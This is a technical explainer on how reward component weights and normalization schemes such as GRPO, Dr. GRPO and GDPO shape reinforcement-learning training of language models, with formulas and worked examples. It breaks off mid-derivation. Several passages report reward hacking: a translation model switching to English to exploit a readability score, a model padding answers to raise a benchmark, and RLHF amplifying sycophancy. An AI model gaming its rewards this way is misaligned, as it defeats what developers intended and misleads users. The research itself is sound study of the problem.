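# Predicting how changes to reward weights and normalization change a trained model's behavior

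## Reward components, weights and the policy they train

Developers train most current language models with reinforcement learning after the models have learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The score usually combines several separate scores. For example, a developer may score correctness, length, format and safety, multiply each score by a weight that sets how much it counts, and add the results. Developers adjust these weights and the rules that rescale the scores before training uses them. Research has only partly answered whether anyone can predict how these adjustments will change the trained model's behavior.

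Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, was trained with many reward components. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers scored solutions mainly on code quality. They added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for length and for poor tool calls, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The length penalty starts from a weighted combination of six quantities, including the number of thinking tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), tool calls and turns. During the run, the developers noticed that the model had started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and no other tool. They discovered such habits by watching the run rather than by predicting them from the weights, and added further rewards in response.

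Training a model to see what a reward weight does takes a lot of compute. In *MMDynOpt-Agent* (2026), a fairly small run of 90 update steps occupied eight H100 processors for about 3.58 days, or 687 GPU-hours. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. He quotes the team behind Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, which had to run multiple experiments to find good settings because the theory of this kind of training is "less developed". After the first release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. A developer who wants to know what a weight of 0.2 would have done in place of 0.1 has to do a second run, unless someone can predict the result.

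### One training step

Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem and the developer uses two reward components, meaning two of the separate scores that make up the training reward. Correctness is 1 or 0. Brevity runs from 0 for a very long response to 1 for a very short one. Each component has a reward weight, the number that multiplies it before the sum, and the weighted sum is the composite reward:

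R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

The model samples four responses. The table gives their composite rewards with the correctness weight at 1 and the brevity weight first at 0.5, then at 2. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | R, brevity weight 0.5 | Advantage | R, brevity weight 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, long | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.65 | 1.4 | −0.10 |
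| B: right, short | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.20 | 2.6 | +1.14 |
| C: wrong, very short | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.46 | 2.0 | +0.52 |
| D: wrong, very long | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.39 | 0.0 | −1.56 |

The advantage measures how much better a response scored than a baseline. Here, it is the response's composite reward minus the average reward of the four responses, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The update then changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect on the update.

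At a brevity weight of 0.5, training makes both right answers more likely. At a weight of 2, it makes both short answers more likely, including the wrong answer C, and makes the right answer A slightly less likely. C's advantage changes sign at a weight of 1. Simple arithmetic on the four responses gives these results, but it doesn't predict how the trained model will behave, because after the update the model writes somewhat different responses, with different scores and a different average, and the run repeats this cycle dozens or hundreds of times.

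### The policy, its anchor and two algorithms

In this literature the model under training is a policy: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. As Lambert sets out, the usual set-up treats a whole response as one action with one score, where classical reinforcement learning would score many small actions along the way. The reference policy is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. To keep the trained policy from straying too far from it, developers often subtract a charge, so that training maximizes

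average R − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one samples responses from the current policy, subtracts each response's log probability under the reference policy from its log probability under the current policy, and averages the differences. The divergence is large when the current policy often produces responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by the coefficient β, so a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy.

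Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of the two algorithms that matter most here, trains an additional network to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. The advantage reflects how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. PPO also stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction since the policy sampled that token, which prevents overly large updates.

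The company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use the additional network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, as in the table above. We call this group normalization. Every token in a response then receives the same advantage.

PPO usually deducts the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, while standard GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term, so the advantage normalization doesn't rescale it. The same KL coefficient β may therefore restrain the policy by different amounts in the two algorithms.

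### Six edits that a developer can make

The simplest edit changes one weight. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for models that reason over images and text, uses a reward of 0.9 times accuracy plus 0.1 times format, and a developer might try 0.8 and 0.2 instead. Format matters a good deal more in this recipe than its weight suggests, because accuracy counts as zero unless the format is perfect. A right answer in perfect format receives 1, a wrong answer in perfect format receives 0.1, and a right answer that breaks the rule of exactly one answer box receives 0.05. *OmniSapiens* (2026), on models of social behavior, sets the task weight to one minus the format weight (0.8 and 0.2, with a further 0.75 on a length term), so raising the format weight also lowers the task weight.

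Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adjusting individual reward weights "does not always yield the intended behavior" when the reward components differ a lot in difficulty. If one component is much easier to satisfy, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

Multiplying all the reward weights by the same positive constant does not change the ranking of the responses. Under group normalization, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant. Without that division, a constant greater than 1 enlarges every advantage, which gives the rewards more weight relative to the KL penalty.

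A developer can also add or remove a reward component, which amounts to moving its weight from or to zero. Adding one introduces a pressure that training lacked, and removing one takes a pressure away entirely. Either change can happen in the middle of a run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training, including one against excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

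A developer can easily change a component's units by accident. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools with a correctness score between −3 and 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. At equal weights, correctness can change the sum by up to six points and format by up to one. Dividing the correctness score by three has the same effect on the sum as dividing its weight by three. This is not true of a curved score such as the length penalty in Composer 2, which rises steeply for the first few units of effort and then flattens. If a developer switches the penalty's input from tokens to thousands of tokens without adjusting its settings, the penalty's shape changes as well as its size.

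The normalization rule can be changed without changing any of the weights. Cursor subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its developers say that when all the responses in a group are equally correct, dividing magnifies small differences in behavior until they dominate the update. Other recipes normalize over the whole batch of prompts. Liu and colleagues use decoupled normalization, which normalizes each component separately before adding them.

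*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), on tool use in several languages, shows how much the rule can matter. The experimenters multiplied the reward by 1.5 or 3 only on the tokens where the model fills in the values of a tool call. This improved training with GRPO but destabilized training with PPO. The paper attributes this to batch-level normalization in the PPO set-up, but only in a single clause, so the contrast is better established than its cause. Still, predicting the effect of the multiplier required knowing which algorithm was used.

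The last edit changes β or sets it to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty as runs grew longer and the rewards became harder to exploit. Without it, no term in the objective ties the policy to its starting point, and a forecaster has one fewer number to use in bounding how far the behavior can move.

### What a forecast has to state

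A testable forecast specifies which behavior will change, in what direction and by how much, which prompts to measure it on, and after how much training. A forecast such as "A length penalty will make the model more concise" is of little use because it is hard to get wrong.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) provides a test case for this. Reinforcement learning had raised a model's accuracy on a benchmark, CL-bench, from 22.8 to 24.6, but it had also made the model's reasoning and answers much longer, and the model failed more often to avoid made-up content, as the task required. The researchers added a length penalty, hoping to improve the model. By the end of the run, median reasoning length on CL-bench was 4,012 tokens and accuracy was 20.91. A vague forecast would have passed as a success. If a forecaster had instead predicted a median under 5,000 tokens and accuracy within a point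 of 24.6, they would have been right about length but badly wrong about accuracy, which ended below its level before any reinforcement learning.

Whether a forecast looks correct can depend on the prompts used to test it. Cursor's curved length penalty is meant to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer on hard ones. If it works, average length over all prompts may barely change, and a forecast about the average would miss the effect. The amount of training also matters. When penalties are added and removed during a run, as one was at steps 25 and 45, measurements at steps 40 and 60 may reflect different rewards.

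Reward scores are easier to forecast than behavior because training directly optimizes them. *RAP* (2026) trained a model to lay out scientific posters, using a reward of 0.4 times a rule-based score plus 0.6 times a score from another model. The total reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.69 over 300 steps. The researchers caution that these curves track the training objective and not the quality of new posters, which they evaluated separately.

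A change to the reward can also raise a model's benchmark score while making its behavior worse. *How2Everything* (2026) describes models trained to write step-by-step instructions, with a reward component that favors answers close to the length of a reference text. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, scored 48.62 on the benchmark with that component and 67.00 without it, while its average answer grew from 97 tokens, the same as the reference average, to 149. The 4-billion-parameter version's score rose from 43.52 to 54.41, and its average answer grew from 98 tokens to 130. The researchers attributed the higher scores to padding and kept the length component. They call the runs without it preliminary, so other differences between the runs may account for part of the gap. A developer who predicted only that the score would rise would have been correct, but would have shipped a wordier model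 by acting on that prediction.

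## Measure how much each component counts after scaling and normalization

A reward component's written weight is a poor guide to how much the component counts in training, because the update depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt scores the same on a component, that component has no effect on that prompt, however large its weight, while a component with widely spread scores can dominate even at a small weight. Forecasting what a new weight will do therefore requires first measuring the component's influence, which is the correlation between its score and the advantage that training actually uses. When influence is near 1, the advantage follows the component almost exactly. When it is near 0, the component hardly affects which responses become more likely. When it is negative, training favors responses that score worse on the component.

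### From weight to influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out this correlation for components added without weights, and the weights are easy to put in. Take a large number of responses to one prompt. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of component i's scores and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between components i and j. Write σ_R for the standard deviation of the composite reward R. Group normalization only shifts and rescales R, which leaves correlations unchanged, so component i's influence is its correlation with R. The covariance of rᵢ with the weighted sum is

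wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the sum runs over the other components j. Dividing by σᵢσ_R turns the covariance into a correlation:

influence of i = (wᵢσᵢ + Σ wⱼρᵢⱼσⱼ) / σ_R

When every weight is 1, this is the paper's Theorem 1, which Ichihara and colleagues state for an infinitely large group. The equation also holds for a real group of 4 or 16 responses if one uses that group's own standard deviations and correlations, but these vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

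In the formula, each weight is always multiplied by its component's standard deviation, so doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation.

Suppose two uncorrelated components both have a weight of 1 and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the same spreads as a pair simulated by Ichihara and colleagues. Then σ_R is √26, or about 5.1, and the influences are 1/5.1 = 0.20 and 5/5.1 = 0.98. Doubling the first weight changes the influences to 0.37 and 0.93, so the second component still determines most comparisons. The first weight would have to be 5 for the two to count equally. Decoupled normalization gives both an influence of 1/√2, or 0.71, without any change to the weights.

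When components conflict, one with a positive weight can have a negative influence. If the same two components have a correlation of −0.5 and both weights are 1, the first component's influence is (1 − 2.5)/√21, or −0.33. Training then favors responses that score worse on the first component, because those responses tend to do well on the component with the larger spread. Doubling the first weight only raises the influence to −0.11. A forecaster who looked at the weights alone would get the direction of the change in the first component wrong. Likewise, a component with a weight of zero has an influence if it correlates with one whose weight isn't zero.

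Decoupled normalization would give each of these two conflicting components an influence of 0.5. It can't make an influence negative when there are only two equally weighted components, but it can when there are three or more and one conflicts strongly enough with the rest.

### The rules, from raw sum to decoupled normalization

The simplest rule uses the composite reward without rescaling it, usually after subtracting a baseline. Each component then counts according to its weight times its spread.

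Batch or running scaling divides by a standard deviation estimated over many prompts, from the current batch or from a running average of past batches. If a developer scales the summed reward this way, every prompt shares one divisor and the components keep their relative influence. Scaling each component by its own divisor before adding evens out their influence, much as decoupled normalization does.

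Group normalization uses a separate divisor for every prompt. Dr. GRPO, as Liu and colleagues describe it, drops only the division by the group's standard deviation, to correct a bias related to question difficulty. Within a single prompt, a component has the same influence under both rules, and Ichihara and colleagues derive the same expression for both, but the rules differ across prompts.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1. Brevity scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt and don't correlate with correctness. Half of the responses are correct on half of the prompts, and all of them are correct on the rest. Across all responses, brevity's influence is 0.52 with group normalization, 0.06 with Dr. GRPO, and 0.14 with decoupled normalization, if the weight of 0.1 is applied after normalizing. The influence is highest with group normalization because,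 where every response is correct, it scales the tiny differences in brevity up to a standard deviation of 1. Cursor left out the division by the standard deviation because of this effect.

Decoupled normalization has two versions. MO-GRPO normalizes each component within the group and adds the results. GDPO also normalizes each component within the group, but it multiplies each one by its weight before adding them, and then normalizes the total over the whole batch.

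The table shows what happens under each rule when a developer changes the scores without touching the weights.

| Rule | One component × 10 | All components × 10 | Constant added to one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum, no baseline | Its influence rises | Advantages grow tenfold | Every advantage shifts; the average update stays the same but gets noisier |
| Sum scaled over the batch | Its influence rises | No change | No change |
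| Group normalization | Its influence rises | No change | No change |
| Dr. GRPO | Its influence rises | Advantages grow tenfold | No change |
| Decoupled normalization | No change | No change | No change |

With a running average, "no change" holds only after the average has adjusted to the new scores. The last row also has a small exception, because implementations add a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero (0.0001 in the code that Ichihara and colleagues print). A component whose scores differ by about that much would lose a good part of its influence.

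The middle column also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. In standard GRPO, the penalty is outside the normalization, so making the advantages ten times larger increases the weight of the rewards relative to the penalty as much as dividing β by ten would. In PPO, the penalty is usually subtracted from the reward before normalization, so it acts as one more component. Multiplying all the other components by ten then shrinks the penalty's share of the total, even if a later normalization returns the total to its old size.

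This balance can also shift during a run. As the responses to a prompt become more alike, σ_R falls, and group normalization divides by a smaller number. If σ_R drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the same difference in reward counts five times as much relative to an unchanged β.

Adding a component also changes the total reward's size and the influence of each existing component. In MO-GRPO, the sum of K uncorrelated normalized components has a standard deviation of √K. Going from two components to three raises it from 1.41 to 1.73, so the combined reward grows about 22% relative to the KL penalty, while each component's influence falls from 0.71 to 0.58. GDPO's extra batch step keeps the total size constant. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without that step.

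### Two responses and two yes/no rewards

Liu and colleagues motivate decoupling with an example in which a prompt has two responses, each scored on two yes/no components, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. Group normalization turns the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) into the same pair of advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, because with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Decoupled normalization leaves (0, 1) at −0.71 and +0.71 but turns (0, 2) into −1.41 and +1.41. A response that scores higher than the other on both components therefore gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one.

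Dr. GRPO also keeps this difference, giving −0.5 and +0.5 for (0, 1) and −1 and +1 for (0, 2). So the example is evidence against group normalization, but it doesn't show that decoupling is better than Dr. GRPO, which is simpler. For larger groups, Liu and colleagues counted how many distinct sets of advantages each rule can produce, and decoupling produced many more than the other two. More distinct sets preserve more detail about the scores, but that detail may not help.

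Their three-response example is less convincing. The first two responses satisfy only the first component and the third satisfies only the second, so all three total 1 and group normalization gives them zero advantage. At equal weights, decoupling also gives them zero advantage, although Liu and colleagues expect nonzero advantages. The normalized scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) on the first component and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) on the second, so they cancel exactly. With two equally weighted components, decoupling gives zero advantage whenever every response in the group has the same total.

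### Decoupling sets weights too

Dividing a reward component by its standard deviation changes its effective weight. A yes/no component that responses satisfy with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so dividing by it multiplies the component's weight by 2 at p = 0.5, by 3.3 at p = 0.9 and by 10 at p = 0.99. The multiplier changes during training as p changes. When a model goes from following a format half of the time to following it 99% of the time, the multiplier on the format component rises fivefold, even though its configured weight stays the same.

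Small groups reduce this effect considerably. In a group of G responses, the most uneven split short of unanimity is one response against the rest, which caps the multiplier at G/√(G−1). The cap is 2.3 for 4 responses, 3.0 for 8 and 4.1 for 16. At p = 0.99, every response follows the format in about 92% of groups of eight, so the component has no effect in those groups. In nearly all of the others, a single response breaks the format. That response gets −2.6 from this component alone, and the other seven get about +0.4 each.

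A graded component, such as a length score that falls slightly with every extra token, will differ between responses even when its average is close to perfect. Normalizing each component separately rescales those small differences to the same scale as large ones on every prompt, so the component keeps affecting training even when there is little left to gain.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for this called SA-MRPO. The method measures each component's saturation s, which is where its batch average falls between the lowest possible score (s = 0) and the highest (s = 1). After decoupled normalization, it multiplies the component's weight by (1 − s)^γ. A larger γ lowers the weights of saturated components more, and with γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO.

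If format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.30, both on a scale from 0 to 1 and with equal weights, then format counts about a seventh as much as correctness at γ = 0.75. This can change which responses training encourages. A response with a normalized format score of +1.5 and a normalized correctness score of −0.5 has a positive advantage under GDPO. According to a formula that Wang and colleagues prove, the advantage turns negative when γ exceeds ln 3 / ln 14, or about 0.42, so training at γ = 0.75 makes that response less likely. Here 3 is the ratio of the two normalized scores, ignoring sign, and 14 is the ratio of the averages' distances from the maximum score of 1 (0.70 for correctness and 0.05 for format).

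Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with correctness and length as the components and two or three training runs per method. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 42.6% with GDPO and 49.9% with SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, while the average answer grew from 487 tokens to 856. This growth is expected when a method discounts a length component that the model has nearly satisfied, so part of the gain in accuracy comes in exchange for longer answers. The untrained model scored 47.8% and averaged 2,212 tokens per answer. SAW, an adaptive method based on how much the scores vary, reached 47.4% at 855 tokens. The difference in accuracy between SAW and SA-MRPO is about as large as the variation between runs.

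In a separate set of single runs, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, and in 10 of them more of its answers exceeded the length limit. Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 changed both scores slightly in the expected directions. Correctness rose from 0.533 to 0.540, and the length reward fell from 0.923 to 0.899.

The method treats all the distance to the top score as room for improvement. If no model can score above 0.6 on a component, that component keeps a large weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also found that the method is sensitive to corrupted rewards.

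### Tests on a toy problem, translation and tool calls

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the rules on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which the policy repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives noisy rewards. The reward had three components, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The second component also subtracted a tenth of the first, which made the two conflict.

For a policy that starts by picking all the options equally often, the influence formula gives the three components influences of 0.97, −0.34 and 0.30 with group normalization, and 0.31, 0.56 and 0.91 with decoupled normalization. The experiment, which used five random seeds, matched these predictions. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the second and third components slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

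The agreement is encouraging, but this problem is easier than the ones developers usually face when they tune weights, where components favor different options. Here, all three components favor the same option on average, and the first is just very noisy. The advantage correlates with an option's true quality at 0.30 under group normalization and 0.91 under decoupling. That difference alone would explain the faster learning.

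The translation experiments are closer to that situation. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. The reward combined BLEURT, which scores translation accuracy, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The readability scores had the larger spread throughout GRPO training. With GRPO, the Llama model raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 by writing English instead of Japanese, since English text contains no difficult Japanese words. BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate language model acting as judge preferred the GRPO translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

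A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that GRPO would raise readability and might lower accuracy, and both happened in all three models. Across the test texts, the standard deviation of readability was 2 to 3.5 times that of BLEURT. This ratio is a rough stand-in because it measures variation between different texts, while the formula needs variation between translations of the same text. At a ratio of 3 and no correlation, BLEURT's influence would be 0.32 and readability's 0.95. At the same ratio, BLEURT's influence turns negative if the correlation is below about −0.33. The two did correlate negatively during MO-GRPO training, though far from perfectly.

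The size of the effect was much harder to predict. Readability rose by 0.23 in the Llama model, by 0.16 in Sarashina, a Japanese model, and by 0.08 in Qwen. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, readability rose by 0.03 and BLEURT didn't fall. A forecaster also can't conclude from an influence of 0.95 that a model will switch to English, because that depends on a loophole in the readability score and on whether the model finds it.

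Two further tests help separate the effect of the loophole from the effect of the scaling. When the Llama model translated into Chinese, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for text in the wrong language. The share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates for the two were 71.5% and 74.0%, after being almost 40 points apart without the penalty. Most of the harm came from one component dominating while it had a loophole, so closing the loophole removed most of the harm, as MO-GRPO had.

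In the other test, Ichihara and colleagues scaled each component by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once on older translation data. This also prevented the exploit, with slightly worse results than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a sensible scale matters more than normalizing within each group. A weakness of fixed values is that scores differ between kinds of text. The Llama model's readability scores averaged 0.43 for translations of news and 0.74 for translations of social media posts, so a fixed mean would put most news translations below the baseline regardless of quality.

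Developers don't always want components to have equal influence. In a third experiment, on following general instructions, one component was a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and the other favored answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score for Qwen from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right behavior when two important components oppose each other, but a developer might disagree because training changed the scores so little.

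Liu and colleagues compared all three rules on tool calling, with correctness and format as the reward components and five runs per rule. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the correct format 5% of the time before training. After training, the rate was 76% with GRPO, 81% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Average accuracy on the tool calls differed much less, at 30.2% with GRPO, 32.8% with GDPO and 29.3% with GRPO without the division. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO and GDPO differed in format by less than one percentage point.

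Scale dominance alone does not seem to explain the 0%. Correctness can change the sum by six times as much as format can, but the same is true within each prompt under standard GRPO, and training with it did teach the format. The difference probably comes from prompts where the responses tie on correctness. There, group normalization scales a format difference up to full size, as it did with brevity in the invented example, while without the division the difference stays small. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, so this explanation remains a guess, but logged rewards from such a run could be used to test it.

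Removing the division doesn't always hurt. In Ichihara and colleagues' Japanese experiments, the judge preferred Dr. GRPO's translations to GRPO's for all three models, and Composer 2 trained successfully without the division. The safer choice seems to depend on what still varies when the main component is tied. Amplifying that variation helps if it reflects something the developer wants the model to learn, such as a required format, but gives a minor matter of style far too much influence.

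### When inventors test their own methods

Nearly all of these results come from teams testing a rule they invented. Such a team can establish that a mechanism exists, since anyone can check the derivation of the influence formula and see the collapse into English in the outputs. But the team can't easily show how the old rule would have done if someone had tried to get the best results from it. Ichihara and colleagues ran GRPO with equal weights, although their theorem implies that a weight of about 3 on BLEURT would have roughly equalized the influences. The run with fixed scaling comes close to that comparison, and it removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage. In the tool-calling task, a fairer baseline for GDPO would be GRPO with the correctness score divided by six. Liu and colleagues did keep the settings of an existing GRPO recipe, which should favor GRPO if it favors either method.

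Wang and colleagues used both GRPO and GDPO as baselines, so they had less at stake in the comparison than GDPO's inventors. GDPO reached 42.6% and GRPO 33.2%, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs, and GDPO's answers were also shorter. This is probably the best independent evidence that decoupling can help, but it comes from one model and one pair of components.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used decoupling in *BalCapRLa*, a method from Apple for training models to describe images, and then removed it to measure its effect. The three reward components (precision, coverage of a reference caption, and quality of language) each run from 0 to 1 and had equal weights in this test. With decoupling, the model scored 52.0 on DCScore, a benchmark of how correct and complete captions are. With the components summed before normalization, it scored 38.0, below the untrained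 model's 43.3, and its captions were less than half as long. The choice of rule clearly still mattered when every component had the same range. Two scores with the same range can have very different spreads within a group.

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. Their models for answering questions about images were about 2 points more accurate on average when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. They used one random seed, and they say they have not isolated the effect of decoupled normalization from that of GDPO's other features. The reward fell sharply toward the end of most GRPO runs, so stopping them earlier might have narrowed the gap.

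After decoupling, developers can also still change the model's behavior by changing the weights. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn music files into short programs, with one reward component for reproducing the notes faithfully and another for readable code. They normalized the components separately, then applied weights of 1.0 and 0.5. If the components were uncorrelated, their influences would be 0.89 and 0.45. The true values were probably higher, because both components gave the same penalty to a program that failed to run, which makes them rise and fall together. When Kim and colleagues raised the readability weight, the programs became more readable and less faithful, as the formula predicts. But when Liu and colleagues halved the weight of a length component that was much easier to satisfy than correctness, the share of answers over the limit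 barely changed, with or without decoupling.

### Measuring influence from logged rewards

A developer can measure influence without training anything new, provided that a run keeps the right records.

1. For every response, log its prompt, each component's score before weighting, the training step and the final advantage, after all scaling and normalization.
2. Subtract from each score the average score on that component for the same prompt. Otherwise, differences between easy and hard prompts will blur the result.
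3. Correlate each component's centered scores with the advantages, over all the responses in a step or in a few neighboring steps. This gives the influence, including the effect of prompts on which only one component varies.
4. Record each component's standard deviation within prompts, the share of prompts on which it varies, the correlations between components and the standard deviation of the advantages. If an influence is low, these numbers will usually show whether the cause is a small spread, a conflict with another component or the weight itself. The last of them shows whether the rewards have gained or lost ground against a separate KL penalty.
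5. Recompute the advantages from the same log with the old settings. They should match the logged ones, and if they don't, the calculation is missing a clipping step, a mask or the small constant in the divisor. Then recompute them with the proposed weight or rule and compare the influences.
6. Repeat this for an early, a middle and a late part of the run, because the spreads change as the model improves. To see how uncertain the numbers are, resample whole prompts rather than single responses. After the new setting has been in use for some steps, log a fresh batch, since the old log contains only responses that the old policy wrote.

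## Calculate the effect of a small change in a reward weight

A component's influence measures how strongly it affects each update, but a developer usually wants to predict a behavior, such as how often answers will include a caveat if brevity is given more weight. For small weight changes, we can estimate this from the current model's responses and their scores, using a formula derived from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective.

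### The policy that maximizes the objective

For one prompt x, the objective for a policy π is

average R under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R = Σ wᵢrᵢ and π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose π can be any probability distribution over responses y. The best one is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the best policy, solve the definition for the reward, which gives R = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and put that into the objective. It becomes

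β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only maximum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains the same proof in slightly different notation. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the formula to combine models trained on different rewards.

Suppose response A scores 0.5 more than response B. At β = 0.5, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes e ≈ 2.7 times what it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.05, it becomes about 22,000 times what it was.

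### The covariance rule

Let f be any behavior that one can measure on a response, such as its length, or 1 if it carries a caveat and 0 if not. When wᵢ rises slightly, the log probability of each response changes at the rate (rᵢ − average rᵢ)/β. Multiplying this by the response's probability and by f, then summing over responses, gives the covariance rule:

rate of change of average f with wᵢ = Cov(f, rᵢ) / β

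As with influence, the relevant covariance is the one within each prompt, averaged over prompts, because training can't move probability from one prompt to another. Here it is calculated on responses from the current policy.

In an invented example, a prompt has four equally likely responses. Two are brief and score 1 on brevity, and two are long and score 0. One of the long responses carries a caveat. No brief response does, so the covariance between brevity and the caveat is 0 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125. With β = 0.5, the slope is −0.25. Adding 0.2 to the brevity weight should cut the caveat rate from 25% to 20%, and the exact formula gives 20.1%. For an increase of 1.0, the slope gives a caveat rate of 0, while the rate at the true optimum is 6.0%.

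For a yes/no behavior that appears in a share p of responses, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between two averages, the component score with the behavior minus the score without it. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.75 × (0 − 0.67), again −0.125. A small change in a weight will therefore barely affect a behavior that the model almost always or almost never shows.

The same rule covers a change in β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the average of f changes with 1/β at the rate Cov(f, R). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They write β for what is 1/β here.)

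The estimate needs a fair number of samples. With 16 responses to the one prompt in the example, the standard error of the slope is about 0.09, a third of the slope. With 16 responses to each of 200 such prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.006.

### Reweight stored responses for a larger change

A straight line fails for large changes because the covariance itself changes. The exact formula avoids this. If the current policy is the optimum for the current weights, the new optimum is the current policy multiplied by exp(Σ Δwᵢrᵢ/β) and renormalized. A developer can therefore keep the stored responses and reweight them. For each response j to a prompt, compute

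uⱼ = exp(Σ Δwᵢrᵢ(yⱼ)/β), then new average f = Σ uⱼfⱼ / Σ uⱼ

and average the result over prompts. On the four responses above, this gives 20.1% and 6.0%.

Reweighting fails when a few responses carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σuⱼ)² / Σuⱼ², measures how evenly the weight is spread. It equals the number of responses when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one response has nearly all the weight. For 16 responses, half of them brief, the effective sample size is 15.4 after adding 0.2 to the reward weight on brevity and 10.1 after adding 1.0.

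It can't drop below 8 in that case, because eight responses share the highest score. It can drop further when scores are graded. If a component's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the effective share of a large sample is about exp(−(Δw·σ/β)²). That leaves 37% when Δw·σ equals β and 1.8% when it is twice β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used this kind of reweighting on 8,192 stored responses per prompt to approximate KL-penalized training. At 1.8%, a pool of that size would be equivalent to about 150 responses, but a pool of 16 would be equivalent to about one.

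The direction of an effect can also reverse as the change grows because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, rare responses with very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. On some reward component, one in ten of the agreeing responses scores 3 and the other nine score 0, while every correcting response scores 0.5. Agreeing responses score lower on average (0.3 against 0.5), so at β = 0.5 the slope is −0.1. Raising the weight by 0.1 reduces agreement slightly, to 49.5%. Raising it by 0.5 increases agreement to 64%, whereas extrapolating from the slope gives 45%.

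Reweighting would detect this only if the sample included the rare responses. They make up 5% of responses, so a sample of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none. The effective sample size does not show whether behaviors are missing from the samples.

### An inequality to check against a sweep

Exact optima also obey a constraint that holds for changes of any size. Let V(w) list the average component scores of the best policy for the weights w, and let K(w) be that policy's KL penalty, including β. Take two settings, w and w′. Under w, the best policy for w does at least as well as the best policy for w′, and the reverse is true under w′:

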